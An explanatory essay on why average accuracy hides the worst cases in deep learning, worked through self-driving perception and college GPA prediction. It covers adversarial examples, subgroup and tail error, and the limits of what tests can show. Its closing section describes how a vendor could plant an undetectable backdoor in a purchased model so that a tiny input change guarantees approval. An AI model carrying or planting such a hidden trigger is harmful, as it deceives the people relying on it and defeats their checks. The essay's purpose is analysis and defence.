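# Worst-case performance of deep learning in safety-critical settings: self-driving cars and college admissions

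## What average accuracy leaves out when predictions drive decisions

Worst-case performance is how badly a system does on the inputs it handles worst. Machine learning engineers usually report a model's average error over the cases it meets, which they estimate on test data. The two measures can differ greatly. A network that finds road users in camera images can be right almost all the time and still miss one pedestrian for a second and a half. A model that predicts students' grades can be close for most applicants and wildly wrong for a few. When a car uses such predictions to decide whether to brake, or a college uses them to decide whom to admit, most of the serious harm comes from those few cases, and a good average can hide them.

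### Training, testing and the average

A deep network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers, with up to many millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or the grades and test scores in an application, and produces a prediction. To set the weights, a training program runs the network on a batch of examples with known answers, measures the error in each prediction, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average error. It repeats this with new batches many thousands of times. Because this standard procedure uses only the average error, a change that helps a thousand examples a little and hurts one badly will go through if the average falls.

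Doing well on the training examples proves little, because a large enough network can memorize them. As CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains in a primer on AI safety, a model also has to work on inputs that it did not meet in training. Engineers therefore hold back part of their data as a test set and compute the average error on that. For n test cases with true values y and predictions p, the usual figure for a numerical prediction is

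(|p₁ − y₁| + |p₂ − y₂| + … + |pₙ − yₙ|) / n.

When each answer is either right or wrong, the average error is the share of answers that are wrong, and accuracy is the share that are right. If the test cases resemble the cases the model will be used on, its average error on the test is a fair estimate of its average error in use.

Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, an article from the AI laboratory DeepMind, that training on one data set and testing on another reveals average-case performance, while a robust system must also perform acceptably in the worst case. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Frueh (2025) reports the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's view that machine learning researchers focus on average accuracy, while safety engineers focus on the worst case. George Pappas,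 who chaired a US National Academies committee on the subject, said that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, but safety-critical systems call for error rates of around one in a billion.

The discussion below uses two examples. One is a network in a self-driving car that identifies pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles in camera images. The other predicts an applicant's college grade point average (GPA, on the usual US scale from 0 to 4.0) to help an admissions office decide whom to admit.

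Many real GPA predictors are not deep networks. Regressions on high-school grades and test scores are common, and models for related admissions tasks are often simple too. *Admission Prediction in Undergraduate Applications* (2024) describes GRADE, a system for Ph.D. admissions at the University of Texas at Austin that used logistic regression to predict admission decisions. Heidari Fard and Tabrizi (2026), in *A Hybrid Machine Learning Approach for Graduate Admission Prediction*, combined boosted decision trees with a comparison to similar past applicants and reported 87% accuracy on a test set. The model was wrong in the other 13% of cases, and the accuracy figure doesn't show which applicants those were. The argument below applies to all of these models because it concerns average accuracy, regardless of how a model makes its predictions.

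### Two grade predictors with the same average error

Suppose Model A's predictions are off by 0.2 grade points for every applicant, while Model B's are off by 0.1 for 95% of applicants and by 2.1 for the other 5%. Both models have a mean error of 0.2, since 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2.1 = 0.2.

Suppose the college admits everyone with a predicted GPA of at least 3.0, and an applicant would in fact earn 3.15. Model A predicts either 2.95 or 3.35, so admission depends on whether the error is downward or upward. If the applicant is among the 95%, Model B predicts 3.05 or 3.25, and the college admits them either way. If the applicant is among the 5%, Model B predicts 1.05, since an upward error of 2.1 would exceed the maximum GPA, and the college rejects them. It would also reject an applicant in that group who would earn a perfect 4.0, because Model B would predict 1.9.

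In a made-up but plausible pool of 1,000 applicants, all would earn GPAs between 2.1 and 4.0. Of these, 600 are capable of 3.0 or better, and 200 of the 1,000 are spread evenly between 2.8 and 3.2. Small errors raise and lower predictions equally often, and the unlucky 5% are otherwise like everyone else.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Largest error | 0.2 | 2.1 |
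| Wrong decisions | 100 | about 78 |
| Wrong decisions on applicants more than 0.2 from the cut-off | 0 | 25 |

Model B makes fewer wrong decisions, which an admissions office might reasonably count in its favor. But 30 of its 78 wrong decisions are rejections of capable students whose predictions were 1.9 or lower, and 25 of those students would have exceeded the cutoff by more than 0.2.

Model A's errors are also easier to catch. If the office had a person read every file with a predicted GPA between 2.8 and 3.2, those files would include all 100 of Model A's wrong decisions. The same review would include Model B's 48 narrow mistakes but none of its 30 gross ones, because a prediction of 1.05 looks like a clear case.

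Mean squared error, which many training programs use, distinguishes these two models. It is 0.04 for Model A and 0.23 for Model B, because squaring gives large errors more weight. But it is still an average, and it is just as easy to construct two models with the same mean squared error and different largest errors.

### Thirty-six wrong frames an hour

Suppose the car's detector is right on 99.9% of frames and processes ten frames a second. In an hour of driving, it would process 36,000 frames and get 36 of them wrong. Pappas's figure of one in a billion, if he meant it per frame, would allow one wrong frame in about 28,000 hours.

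But most of the 36 wrong frames have no effect, and the first reason is tracking. A tracker is software that remembers the objects in recent frames, so a car that vanishes from one frame stays on the list. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) works through an example with a stopped car ahead. The tracker drops the stopped car only after nine missed frames in a row, and five more misses cause a crash. At ten frames a second, that is 1.4 seconds of continuous failure. If misses were independent and each had a one in a thousand chance, fourteen in a row would have a probability of 10⁻⁴².

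A network that misses an object in one frame will probably miss it in the next, because frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, with the same glare and the same oddly shaped object. Its misses are therefore not independent. *The missing link* (2021), a study of safety arguments for driving perception, describes the hazard as a pattern across a sequence of frames, while the detector works on one frame at a time. In its account, a formula is needed to connect the two, and that formula may change with the conditions.

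Ignoring the sequence of frames altogether gives an absurdly high crash rate. Salvi and colleagues also made a deliberately pessimistic calculation for a publicly available detector that missed a car in the critical area on roughly 23% of frames. They counted each such miss as a crash, assumed a stopped car every 500 meters, and got a rate of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per frame, or about 18 an hour. The per-frame error rate alone is therefore compatible with anything from constant collisions to none.

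Using several types of sensor adds a second layer of protection. Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, fail in different circumstances from cameras, so one sensor can reveal another's mistake. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) proposes a monitor that cross-checks sensors and tests whether detections are physically plausible, but acknowledges that a monitor simpler than the main system can detect only some of that system's errors.

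Cautious planning is the third layer. A car that keeps its distance and slows down when in doubt can avoid a crash even if it detects a hazard late. In the simulations of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), a perception failure led to an accident only if the driving policy, which chooses the car's actions, also mishandled the same hazard. These double failures were rarer than failures of the policy alone. That ranking depends on the failure rates the modelers chose, so it may not hold for a particular car.

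The dangerous errors are the ones that outlast all three layers. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a simulator by feeding faulty perception to Apollo, an open-source driving system. The car followed another vehicle toward a red light while the researchers made that vehicle disappear from its perception at random. Raising the detection rate reduced collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if each gap was short enough.

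In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment, simulating 18,356 crossings of an intersection without traffic lights. They corrupted what the car perceived in about half of the runs, for instance by hiding a vehicle, inventing one, or delaying the information. Without corruption, the odds of a collision were about one in a hundred. Intermittent errors multiplied the odds by 2.34, and errors set to last the whole run multiplied them by 3.86. The second figure probably understates the danger of a lasting error, because a random draw at the start left many of those runs with no error. Error probabilities of 1% and 5% produced no significant rise in collisions, while 50% raised the odds more than eightfold.

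Which vehicle the error concerned also mattered. Hiding or inventing the first car in the crossing traffic raised the odds sixfold, whereas doing the same with the third car lowered them. These multipliers come from one intersection with one pattern of traffic and would not apply to another. In general, though, errors of the same kind can have very different consequences, and an accuracy score counts them alike.

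Short errors can also be harmful. Piazzoni and colleagues tested a case in which a pedestrian steps into the car's path. They let the system detect the pedestrian in every frame but made it repeatedly lose the track, so each detection could look like a new object. Without a continuous track, the car could not estimate the pedestrian's speed, and it failed to brake as the chance of losing the track neared one half.

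They designed that test after a real death. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash. It labeled her a vehicle, then an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian except near a crosswalk, and each wrong label led to a wrong assumption about where she was going. By a count of missed objects, the system did well that night, but its error lasted more than five seconds. The car carried a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, but the extra sensors could not correct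 the error because the software misinterpreted their data.

### Why the same error costs different things

The two settings differ most in how much time there is to correct a bad prediction. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) puts delayed perception in the worst class for controllability because a driver has no time to override the system. The operator in the Uber car looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Any safeguard against a car's bad prediction must therefore already be running when the prediction is made. An admissions office has weeks to ask for a missing transcript or give the file to a second reader before anything happens to the applicant.

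The harms also differ in kind. A perception failure in a self-driving car can kill someone who never agreed to the risk. A wrong prediction in admissions causes no physical injury, so an engineer would not call the system safety-critical, but it can keep someone from a degree or a career. *Proactive and Reactive Engagement of Artificial Intelligence Methods for Education* (2023) lists two such errors, rejecting a worthy applicant and admitting an unworthy one. A college can reverse a rejection while it has places left. After that, the applicant has to try another college or wait another year.

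Only the applicant can appeal, and this safeguard is weaker than it seems. Rejected applicants may not know that a model was involved, and they can't produce the best evidence of a mistake, which is the grades they would have earned at that college. The worst errors in admissions are less violent than those on the road but much harder to notice, because a crash leaves a wreck and a data log, while a wrongful rejection leaves no sign of the error in the college's records.

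In both settings, a model's flaw repeats wherever that model runs, whereas a bad human driver is only one driver. In December 2023, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backward at an odd angle, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) traced both collisions to the same wrong prediction of how the pickup would move. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars drove into freeway lanes with active construction. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, covers 3,871 vehicles and lists 100% of them as having the defect.

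One advantage of a fleet is that a repair can reach every car that has the fault. Every affected car had new software by June 29, but the update did not fully fix the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eleven more incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 9, though none caused a collision or injury.

An admissions model repeats its flaw across a pool of applicants. *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests* (Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims, 2023) used 13,248 applications to a single selective US college. In a pool of that size, Model B's unlucky 5% would be about 660 people. If they have something in common, such as schools with an unusual grading scale, the model will misjudge them all, whereas human readers might have disagreed with one another. Any correction also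 comes late, because the college sees its first grades months after it has sent out refusals, and only for the students it admitted.

Applying to several colleges normally protects a student against one office's mistake. That protection shrinks if the colleges use similar models. *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (2026) cites research on algorithmic monoculture, in which several models make correlated decisions about the same case. An applicant whom one model badly underrates may then get the same decision from every college.

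## Five meanings of "worst case"

Researchers use "worst case" for at least five quantities. Some are the error on a single input and others are the average error over an unfavorable set of inputs, so a model can look safe by one measure and dangerous by another. In the formulas below, f(x) is the model's prediction for input x, y is the true outcome, and the error is |f(x) − y|. For a yes-or-no answer, the error is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right.

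### The largest error over an input domain

The strictest measure is the largest error on any case in a stated domain D:

max |f(x) − y| over all (x, y) in D.

For the car, D might contain every daylight image of a pedestrian less than 40 meters away, and the error would be the distance between the pedestrian's true position and the network's estimate. For the college, D might contain every possible application from a student with high-school grades between 2.0 and 4.0.

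The largest error means little unless the domain D is stated. Adding night scenes to D can raise the largest error but never lower it, and D can be so wide that no model does well on it. In admissions, two applicants with identical files can earn different GPAs, so D has to pair each file with every GPA that could follow. If any GPA from 0 to 4.0 could follow, a prediction of p can be off by p or by 4 − p, and the larger of those is at least 2.0. Every GPA predictor therefore has a largest error of at least 2.0 on that domain. The problem is smaller for the car, because a clear image of a nearby pedestrian mostly determines where she is.

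*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a survey of decision-making when probabilities are uncertain, warns that this approach can be too conservative because it treats all cases in the domain alike, however improbable. The survey also connects the approach to probability. If D contains 99% of the cases a model meets, the largest error over D is at least the 99th percentile of the model's errors, so at most 1% of cases can have a larger error. Nothing limits the error on that 1%, which is six frames a minute for a car processing ten frames a second.

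### The largest error near one input

A narrower measure starts from one known input x₀ and a small distance ε:

max |f(x) − y| over all x within distance ε of x₀, where y is the truth about x.

In the driving case, x₀ could be a photograph of a pedestrian, and ε could allow each pixel value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255. The error is 1 if the detector misses the pedestrian in any of the altered photographs. In the admissions case, x₀ could be one application, and ε could allow changes of up to 0.05 in high-school GPA and 30 points on the SAT, a US admissions test scored from 400 to 1600.

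This measure became prominent after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network misclassify them. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a barely visible change that worked. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labeled a series of altered pictures "ostrich." The researchers named such inputs adversarial examples.

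The changes have to be chosen carefully. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, one small network made no errors when the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Changes chosen to cause errors averaged 0.058 and made it misclassify every image.

Simple models have adversarial examples too, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out for linear classifiers. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight w and adds the results. If each input can change by up to its own ε, the prediction can change by up to

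|w₁|ε₁ + |w₂|ε₂ + … + |wₙ|εₙ.

A photograph contains hundreds of thousands of numbers or more, so tiny changes to each one can add up to a large change in a model's output. A GPA regression has few inputs, so its prediction changes less. Suppose it predicts 0.5 × high-school GPA + 0.001 × SAT score + 0.1. The changes allowed above can move its prediction by at most 0.055, with 0.025 from the GPA and 0.03 from the SAT score. That is still enough to lower the prediction for an applicant with a 3.5 GPA and a 1200 SAT score from 3.05 to 2.995, below the college's cutoff of 3.0.

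Image networks remain vulnerable even when engineers train them to resist such changes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of these networks with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the most robust network classified 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network. When attack software could shift each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255, the robust network's accuracy fell to 75.28%. That figure is an average over test pictures, each altered in the worst way the software could find. The network could still fail on nearly every picture in some group, and a stronger attack might lower the average.

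A classifier with a low average error can still make errors close to most inputs. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) calculated that, for random strings of 10,000 bits, any classifier with a 1% error rate can be made to misclassify half of all strings by changing about 117 bits. No training method could do better in this setting, but the number does not carry over to photographs or applications, which are not random strings.

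### The average error of the worst-off subpopulation

A model may also serve one kind of case badly. To measure this, an analyst chooses the attributes Z that can define a group and a minimum share α of all cases, and then computes

W(α) = the highest mean error in any group defined by Z with a share of at least α.

For the car, Z could be the hour, the weather and the pedestrian's distance, and the worst 5% might be distant pedestrians on wet roads at dusk. For the college, Z could be the applicant's school, test score and intended major. In a pool of 1,000, the worst 5% would be 50 applicants, perhaps from small schools with an unusual grading scale. Without the minimum share, the worst group could be a single person.

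The obvious method is to list some groups, compute the mean error in each and report the highest, but this can miss a group that nobody listed. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) shows that controlling the worst error over known groups does not directly control the error in an omitted group, which may even end up higher than under ordinary training. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), an algorithm looked for groups in chest X-rays and skin-lesion images without using patient records. The groups it found had larger performance gaps than groups defined by recorded attributes such as sex.

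Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, estimate W(α) without a list of groups. They take cases with known outcomes that were not used to train the model and split them into two parts. They train a second model on one part to predict the first model's error from the attributes Z. They then use the second model to rank the cases in the other part by predicted error, and average the predicted errors of the worst fraction α. They correct this average by the gap between predicted and actual errors in that fraction. Finally, they swap the parts, repeat these steps and average the results.

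The second model separates bad predictions from bad luck by estimating the average error among similar applicants. If a student falls ill and earns a 2.0 instead of a 3.5, the error is large, but it doesn't show that predictions for students like her are generally bad. The method therefore depends on how well the second model works. It also needs a lot of data for small groups, because the possible error in the estimate grows in proportion to 1/α.

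Li and colleagues applied the method to models that predict a patient's best dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, using records of 4,788 patients. They let any recorded attribute define a group and set α at 5%, roughly the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or older. Linear regression did about as well as three other common methods, even on small groups. But all four had a much higher squared error in the worst 5% than on average, up to six times as high.

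They also tested whether the measure could help choose a model for future use. They compared four networks that identify land use in satellite images, all about 60% accurate on images from 2002–2013. A network called DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss on those images, but one built on CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, did best on the worst-subpopulation estimate. On images from 2016–2018, the CLIP-based network was 56% accurate and DenseNet IRM 51%. In Africa, where all four did worst, the figures were 38% and 31%. The estimate therefore identified the better network using only the older images, though four networks and one data set are thin evidence.

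### The average error under the worst distribution

The cases a model meets in use may come in different proportions from those in its test data. An analyst can allow for such a distribution shift by specifying a set S of possible distributions and computing

max over all P in S of the mean error under P.

Suppose a detector's mean position error is 0.2 meters by day and 0.8 meters at night, and 10% of the test images are night scenes. Its average error on the test set is 0.26 meters. If S contains every mix with up to 30% night scenes, the worst average is 0.38 meters. For the college, S could contain every applicant pool in which no kind of applicant is more than twice as common as last year. The 5% of applicants for whom Model B is off by 2.1 could then become 10% of the pool, which would raise Model B's mean error from 0.2 to 0.3.

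Kuhn and colleagues describe several ways to define S. One is to include every distribution with a given mean. If we know only that a model's errors have a mean of 0.2, Markov's inequality implies that at most 0.2/2.1, or about 9.5%, of them can be 2.1 or larger. Some distributions reach that limit, so Model B is not the worst model compatible with its average.

Another way is to include every distribution close to the observed one, which makes the set depend on how closeness is defined. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common choice, the set contains only reweightings of the recorded cases. If the test data contain no overturned truck, no distribution in the set contains one either. The Wasserstein distance instead measures how much probability must be moved between cases, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. A set based on it can include cases that differ somewhat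 from the recorded ones. That seems better suited to a car that will meet unfamiliar objects, although an overturned truck may still be too far from anything in the data.

### The tail average

The tail average is the mean error over the worst fraction α of cases, whatever those cases have in common. In finance it goes by the name conditional value at risk (CVaR). To estimate it from test data, an analyst sorts the errors and averages the largest ones. An equivalent formula is

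min over t of [t + (mean of max(|f(x) − y| − t, 0)) / α].

All of Model A's errors are 0.2, so its 5% tail average is 0.2. The worst 5% of Model B's errors are all 2.1, so its 5% tail average is 2.1. With t = 0.1, the formula gives the same result for Model B, 0.1 + (0.05 × 2.0)/0.05 = 2.1.

| Worst fraction averaged | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the ordinary mean) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
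| 10% | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 2.1 |

The ordinary mean barely constrains this tail. Because errors cannot be negative, a mean of 0.2 implies only that the average error in the worst 5% of cases is at most 0.2/0.05 = 4.0, which is the whole GPA scale.

For the car, a tail average over single frames is the same whether the wrong frames are scattered over an hour or come in a row, so it misses the long gaps in detection that cause crashes. It would be better to count a whole encounter with a pedestrian as one case. The error could be the longest time the detector lost the pedestrian, and the tail average would cover the worst 1% of encounters.

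### How the five measures relate

The worst-subpopulation error depends on which attributes can define a group. Model B's unlucky 5% are otherwise like everyone else, so if only home state and intended major can define a group, every large group has a mean error of about 0.2. If the prediction also counts as an attribute, an analyst can pick out everyone with a predicted GPA of 1.9 or lower, and that group's mean error is 2.1. If any feature of a case can define a group, including its true outcome and therefore its error, the worst group is the 5% of cases with the largest errors, and the worst-subpopulation error equals the tail average. Li and colleagues describe letting any feature define a group as the most conservative choice of attributes.

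W(α) is also the mean error under the worst distribution in which no kind of case, as defined by Z, is more than 1/α times as common as before. For example, if α is 5%, a group that makes up 5% of a pool can become 20 times as common, which makes it the entire pool. If S instead contains every distribution on a domain, the worst one puts all its probability on the worst case, and the result is the largest error over that domain.

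For one population of cases and one value of α, the measures come in a fixed order:

mean error ≤ worst-subpopulation error ≤ tail average ≤ largest error.

Li and colleagues also set a limit on the worst-subpopulation error and find the smallest group size at which a model meets it. If the limit is 0.3 and any feature can define a group, Model A meets it for groups of every size, while Model B meets it only for groups that make up at least half the pool.

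The largest error near one input fits only partly into this order. It can't exceed the largest error over a domain that contains all the nearby inputs. But a network can be right near every test photograph and still miss a pedestrian in a costume unlike anything in those photographs. Conversely, a tail average computed on ordinary photographs leaves out adversarial examples.

### Wrong answers and changed answers

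All five measures compare predictions with the truth, but many studies of adversarial examples check only whether the model's output changes. Diochnos and colleagues distinguish three ways to judge the prediction for an altered input: comparing it with the original prediction, with the truth about the original input, or with the truth about the altered input. All three give the same result if the original prediction was right and the alteration doesn't change the truth.

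In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues use the comparison between predictions. They call a decision safe if the network assigns the same class everywhere in a region around the image. The user must choose a region in which a person would also see the same class everywhere. They take this approach partly because image recognition has no formal specification. Nobody can write down exactly which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian.

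The comparisons can disagree. Suppose a photograph shows a pedestrian just behind the curb, and an altered version shows her ten centimeters farther forward, in the road. The network classifies her as "off the road" both times. Its answer for the altered photograph matches both its original answer and the truth about the original photograph, so only a comparison with the truth about the altered photograph reveals the mistake.

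A stable model can also be wrong often. A network that labeled every object a vehicle would never change its answer, and neither would a model that predicted a 3.0 for every applicant.

In admissions, a slightly altered application often has no true outcome to compare with the prediction, because no real student has that application and will go on to earn grades. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that judging altered inputs by the original's label has the advantage of requiring only that one label. A college can also check properties that require no outcomes, such as whether better high-school grades ever lower a prediction. Because the model is a fixed calculation, it may be possible to prove such a property for every possible application.

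### Large errors and large harms

None of the five measures depends on what anyone does with the prediction. Of the 50 applicants whom Model B misjudges by 2.1, the college wrongly rejects 30. The other 20 would have earned less than 3.0, so the college would have rejected them even with an accurate prediction. A prediction of 2.98 for someone who would earn a 3.02 is off by only 0.04, but it leads the college to reject a capable student.

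An analyst can replace error with harm in any of the formulas, and this can change which model looks better. Suppose every wrong decision counts as a harm of 1. Model B then does less harm on average, with about 78 wrong decisions to Model A's 100. The worst 5% of the pool is 50 applicants, and both models make more wrong decisions than that, so both have a 5% tail average of 1 and Model A's large advantage disappears. An office that considers it worse to reject a future 4.0 student than a future 3.02 student would give more weight to mistakes far from the cutoff and would probably prefer Model A again.

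The size of an error can be just as misleading about its consequences on the road. If the network is off by two meters in locating a pedestrian on a sidewalk 80 meters away, the car may behave no differently. But an error of 20 centimeters at the curb can make someone who has stepped into the lane look like someone waiting to cross.

A limit on the largest error is still useful because it shows where harm can occur, so a second reading of the files near the cutoff could catch all of Model A's wrong decisions. If position estimates are never off by more than 20 centimeters, the car can plan as though every pedestrian were 20 centimeters closer, and errors in position alone will not cause a collision. This margin delays the car slightly. A college using Model A could lower its cutoff to 2.8 and never reject anyone who would earn at least a 3.0. But it would also admit some students who would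 earn as little as 2.6, and if the number of places is fixed, each of them would take a place from someone else.

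## Why test data cannot reveal the worst case

### What a clean test shows

A test in which nothing goes wrong limits how often a system can be failing. Suppose a system fails on a share p of the cases it meets, and a tester tries n cases that come independently from the same mix. The chance that all n go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

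(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n.

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result, 3/n, is a 95% upper limit because if the true rate were higher, fewer than one test in twenty would show no failures. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

If a detector tracks every pedestrian in 1,000 independent encounters, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in a billion would take three billion trials without a failure, so nobody can show that a car is safe enough by test driving alone. Counting video frames as trials doesn't help, because neighboring frames are not independent.

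A college can apply the same rule to large errors. If a GPA model was never off by more than 1.0 on 1,000 past students, up to 0.3% of its predictions could still be off by more than that, or about 40 people in a pool of 13,248 applicants. But the college has grades only for students it admitted. Those students are not a random sample of applicants, so the 0.3% limit doesn't cover the people the model would reject.

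The rule also doesn't show how bad the failures are or which inputs cause them. The errors for those 40 applicants could be 1.1 or 3.0. On the road, the failures could all involve one kind of pedestrian. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 encounters were with wheelchair users. The approximation 3/n is too rough for so few trials, but the exact equation gives an upper limit of 26% on the miss rate for that group. A detector that misses one wheelchair user in four would still detect all ten about 6% of the time.

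Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a trial's researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. Similarly, a driving test that recorded only collisions would count a near miss as a success.

### A spike between the samples

In *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) calculated how much well-chosen data a tester would need to guarantee a limit on the largest error.

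In this setting, each case has d inputs, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and an unknown target function gives the right answer for every case. A learner must produce a model from the right answers at m points. These answers contain no noise, and the learner can use earlier answers to choose later points. The only other information it has is that the target is itself a ReLU network with L layers, a given width and weights no larger than c. (A ReLU unit leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.) A model has uniform accuracy ε if it is within ε of the target at every point of the domain. The learner must achieve this for every target in the class.

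The proof uses a narrow spike. Dividing the domain into equal cells, with k along each side, gives kᵈ cells. If there are fewer samples than cells, at least one cell has no sample. A small ReLU network can rise to a peak inside that cell and be zero everywhere else. If every answer the learner receives is zero, the target could be this spike or zero everywhere, and the learner has to return the same model in both cases. For one of them, the model is wrong by at least half the height of the spike. Choosing the points adaptively doesn't help, because zeros give no hint about where to look next. Choosing them at random doesn't help either, because with twice as many cells as samples, at least half the cells contain no sample.

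The number of samples needed depends on how tall a spike can be. A spike's height is its steepness times half the width of its cell. Each layer of a network can multiply the steepness by an amount that depends on the layer's weights and width, so the greatest possible steepness, s, grows exponentially with the network's depth. To keep every hidden spike below ε, the learner needs cells with a width of roughly ε/s and a sample in each, which takes about (s/ε)ᵈ samples for a network with d inputs.

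For an accuracy of 1/1024 and layers up to 3d units wide, Berner and colleagues proved that

m ≥ (2 × cᴸ × (3d)ᴸ⁻²)ᵈ.

With 15 inputs, seven layers and weights up to 2, that is about 10¹⁶⁰ samples, far more than there are atoms in the universe. They also proved that a number of samples exponential in d is enough. Because the weights limit how steep the target can be, a learner with a fine enough grid of samples can copy the answer from a nearby one.

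The average error is much easier to control, because a spike that fills one cell in a million barely affects it. For average squared error, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) compares the largest and mean errors for a related class, functions that ReLU networks can approximate well. No method can guarantee that the largest error falls faster than N to the power −1/d, where N is the number of samples and d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, halving that error takes about a million times as much data. For the mean error with many inputs, the paper's limit still allows the error to fall by about half when the data double.

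This difficulty does not affect every kind of function. A polynomial in one variable with m coefficients can't have a spike in one place without changing elsewhere, so m samples determine it exactly. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) contrasted networks with such classical functions in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*. A network may need only a few weights to represent a spike that no practical number of samples would find.

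Berner and colleagues also looked for the effect in ordinary training. They used random networks with one or three inputs as targets and trained other networks on 100 to 100,000 samples from each. They did 8,640 runs, varying the width, batch size and random seed. The largest error was clearly higher than the mean error, and with one input it seemed to level off as the samples increased. In one case with 100 samples, the mean error was 0.00024, but the largest was 0.0027 because the samples missed spikes in the target. In a separate demonstration with 1,000 samples of a wavy curve, the mean error was 0.0028 and the largest was 0.19, almost 70 times as high. A thousand samples cover the range of a single input densely, so these conditions are milder than when the input is a photograph.

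### What knowledge of the target can change

The theorem is about guarantees for a whole class of targets. Any learning method does badly on at least one target in the class. That target may look nothing like the true relation between photographs and pedestrians, or between applications and grades. Berner and colleagues left open whether such targets are typical. Their domain also contains every combination of input values, which for a camera would include pure static.

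Knowing more about the target can reduce the data needed. Suppose a college knew that a student's expected college GPA never changes by more than 1 point per point of high-school GPA, or by more than 0.002 per SAT point. It could divide applicants into 240 cells, each 0.2 wide in high-school GPA and 100 points wide in SAT score. If it learned the expected GPA at the center of each cell, it could predict the expected GPA to within 0.2 for everyone. But eight more inputs with ten cells each would raise the number of cells to 24 billion, so the college would need to know something stronger, such as that most inputs have separate, additive effects.

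In *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) found that, with noisy data, there are target functions for which the largest error of a fitted ReLU network shrinks no faster than n to the power −1/(d + 1), where n is the number of data points and d is the number of inputs. This can happen even when the network's average squared error shrinks at the best possible rate. With nine inputs, halving the largest error would take about a thousand times as much data. Networks whose units bend smoothly instead of at a sharp corner can do much better if the target is a combination of functions that each depend on only a few inputs.

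A college that assumes students' prospects vary smoothly with their grades and SAT scores can't confirm this from test data alone. Even if a thousand samples vary gently, there could be a steep spike between two of them. The assumption is easier to defend for grades than for images, because there is no obvious reason why a few SAT points should transform a student's prospects, whereas moving a pedestrian by a few centimeters can put her in the road.

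### Failures that no feasible query finds

The spikes in these proofs might never occur in a real network by accident. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that someone can plant similar failures deliberately, and that no feasible amount of querying will find them.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that buys a loan model from an outside company. The bank can check the model's accuracy on held-out applications, but random checks will miss its behavior on rare inputs. A dishonest company could build the model so that a tiny change to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, guarantees approval. A college that buys an admissions model would face the same risk.

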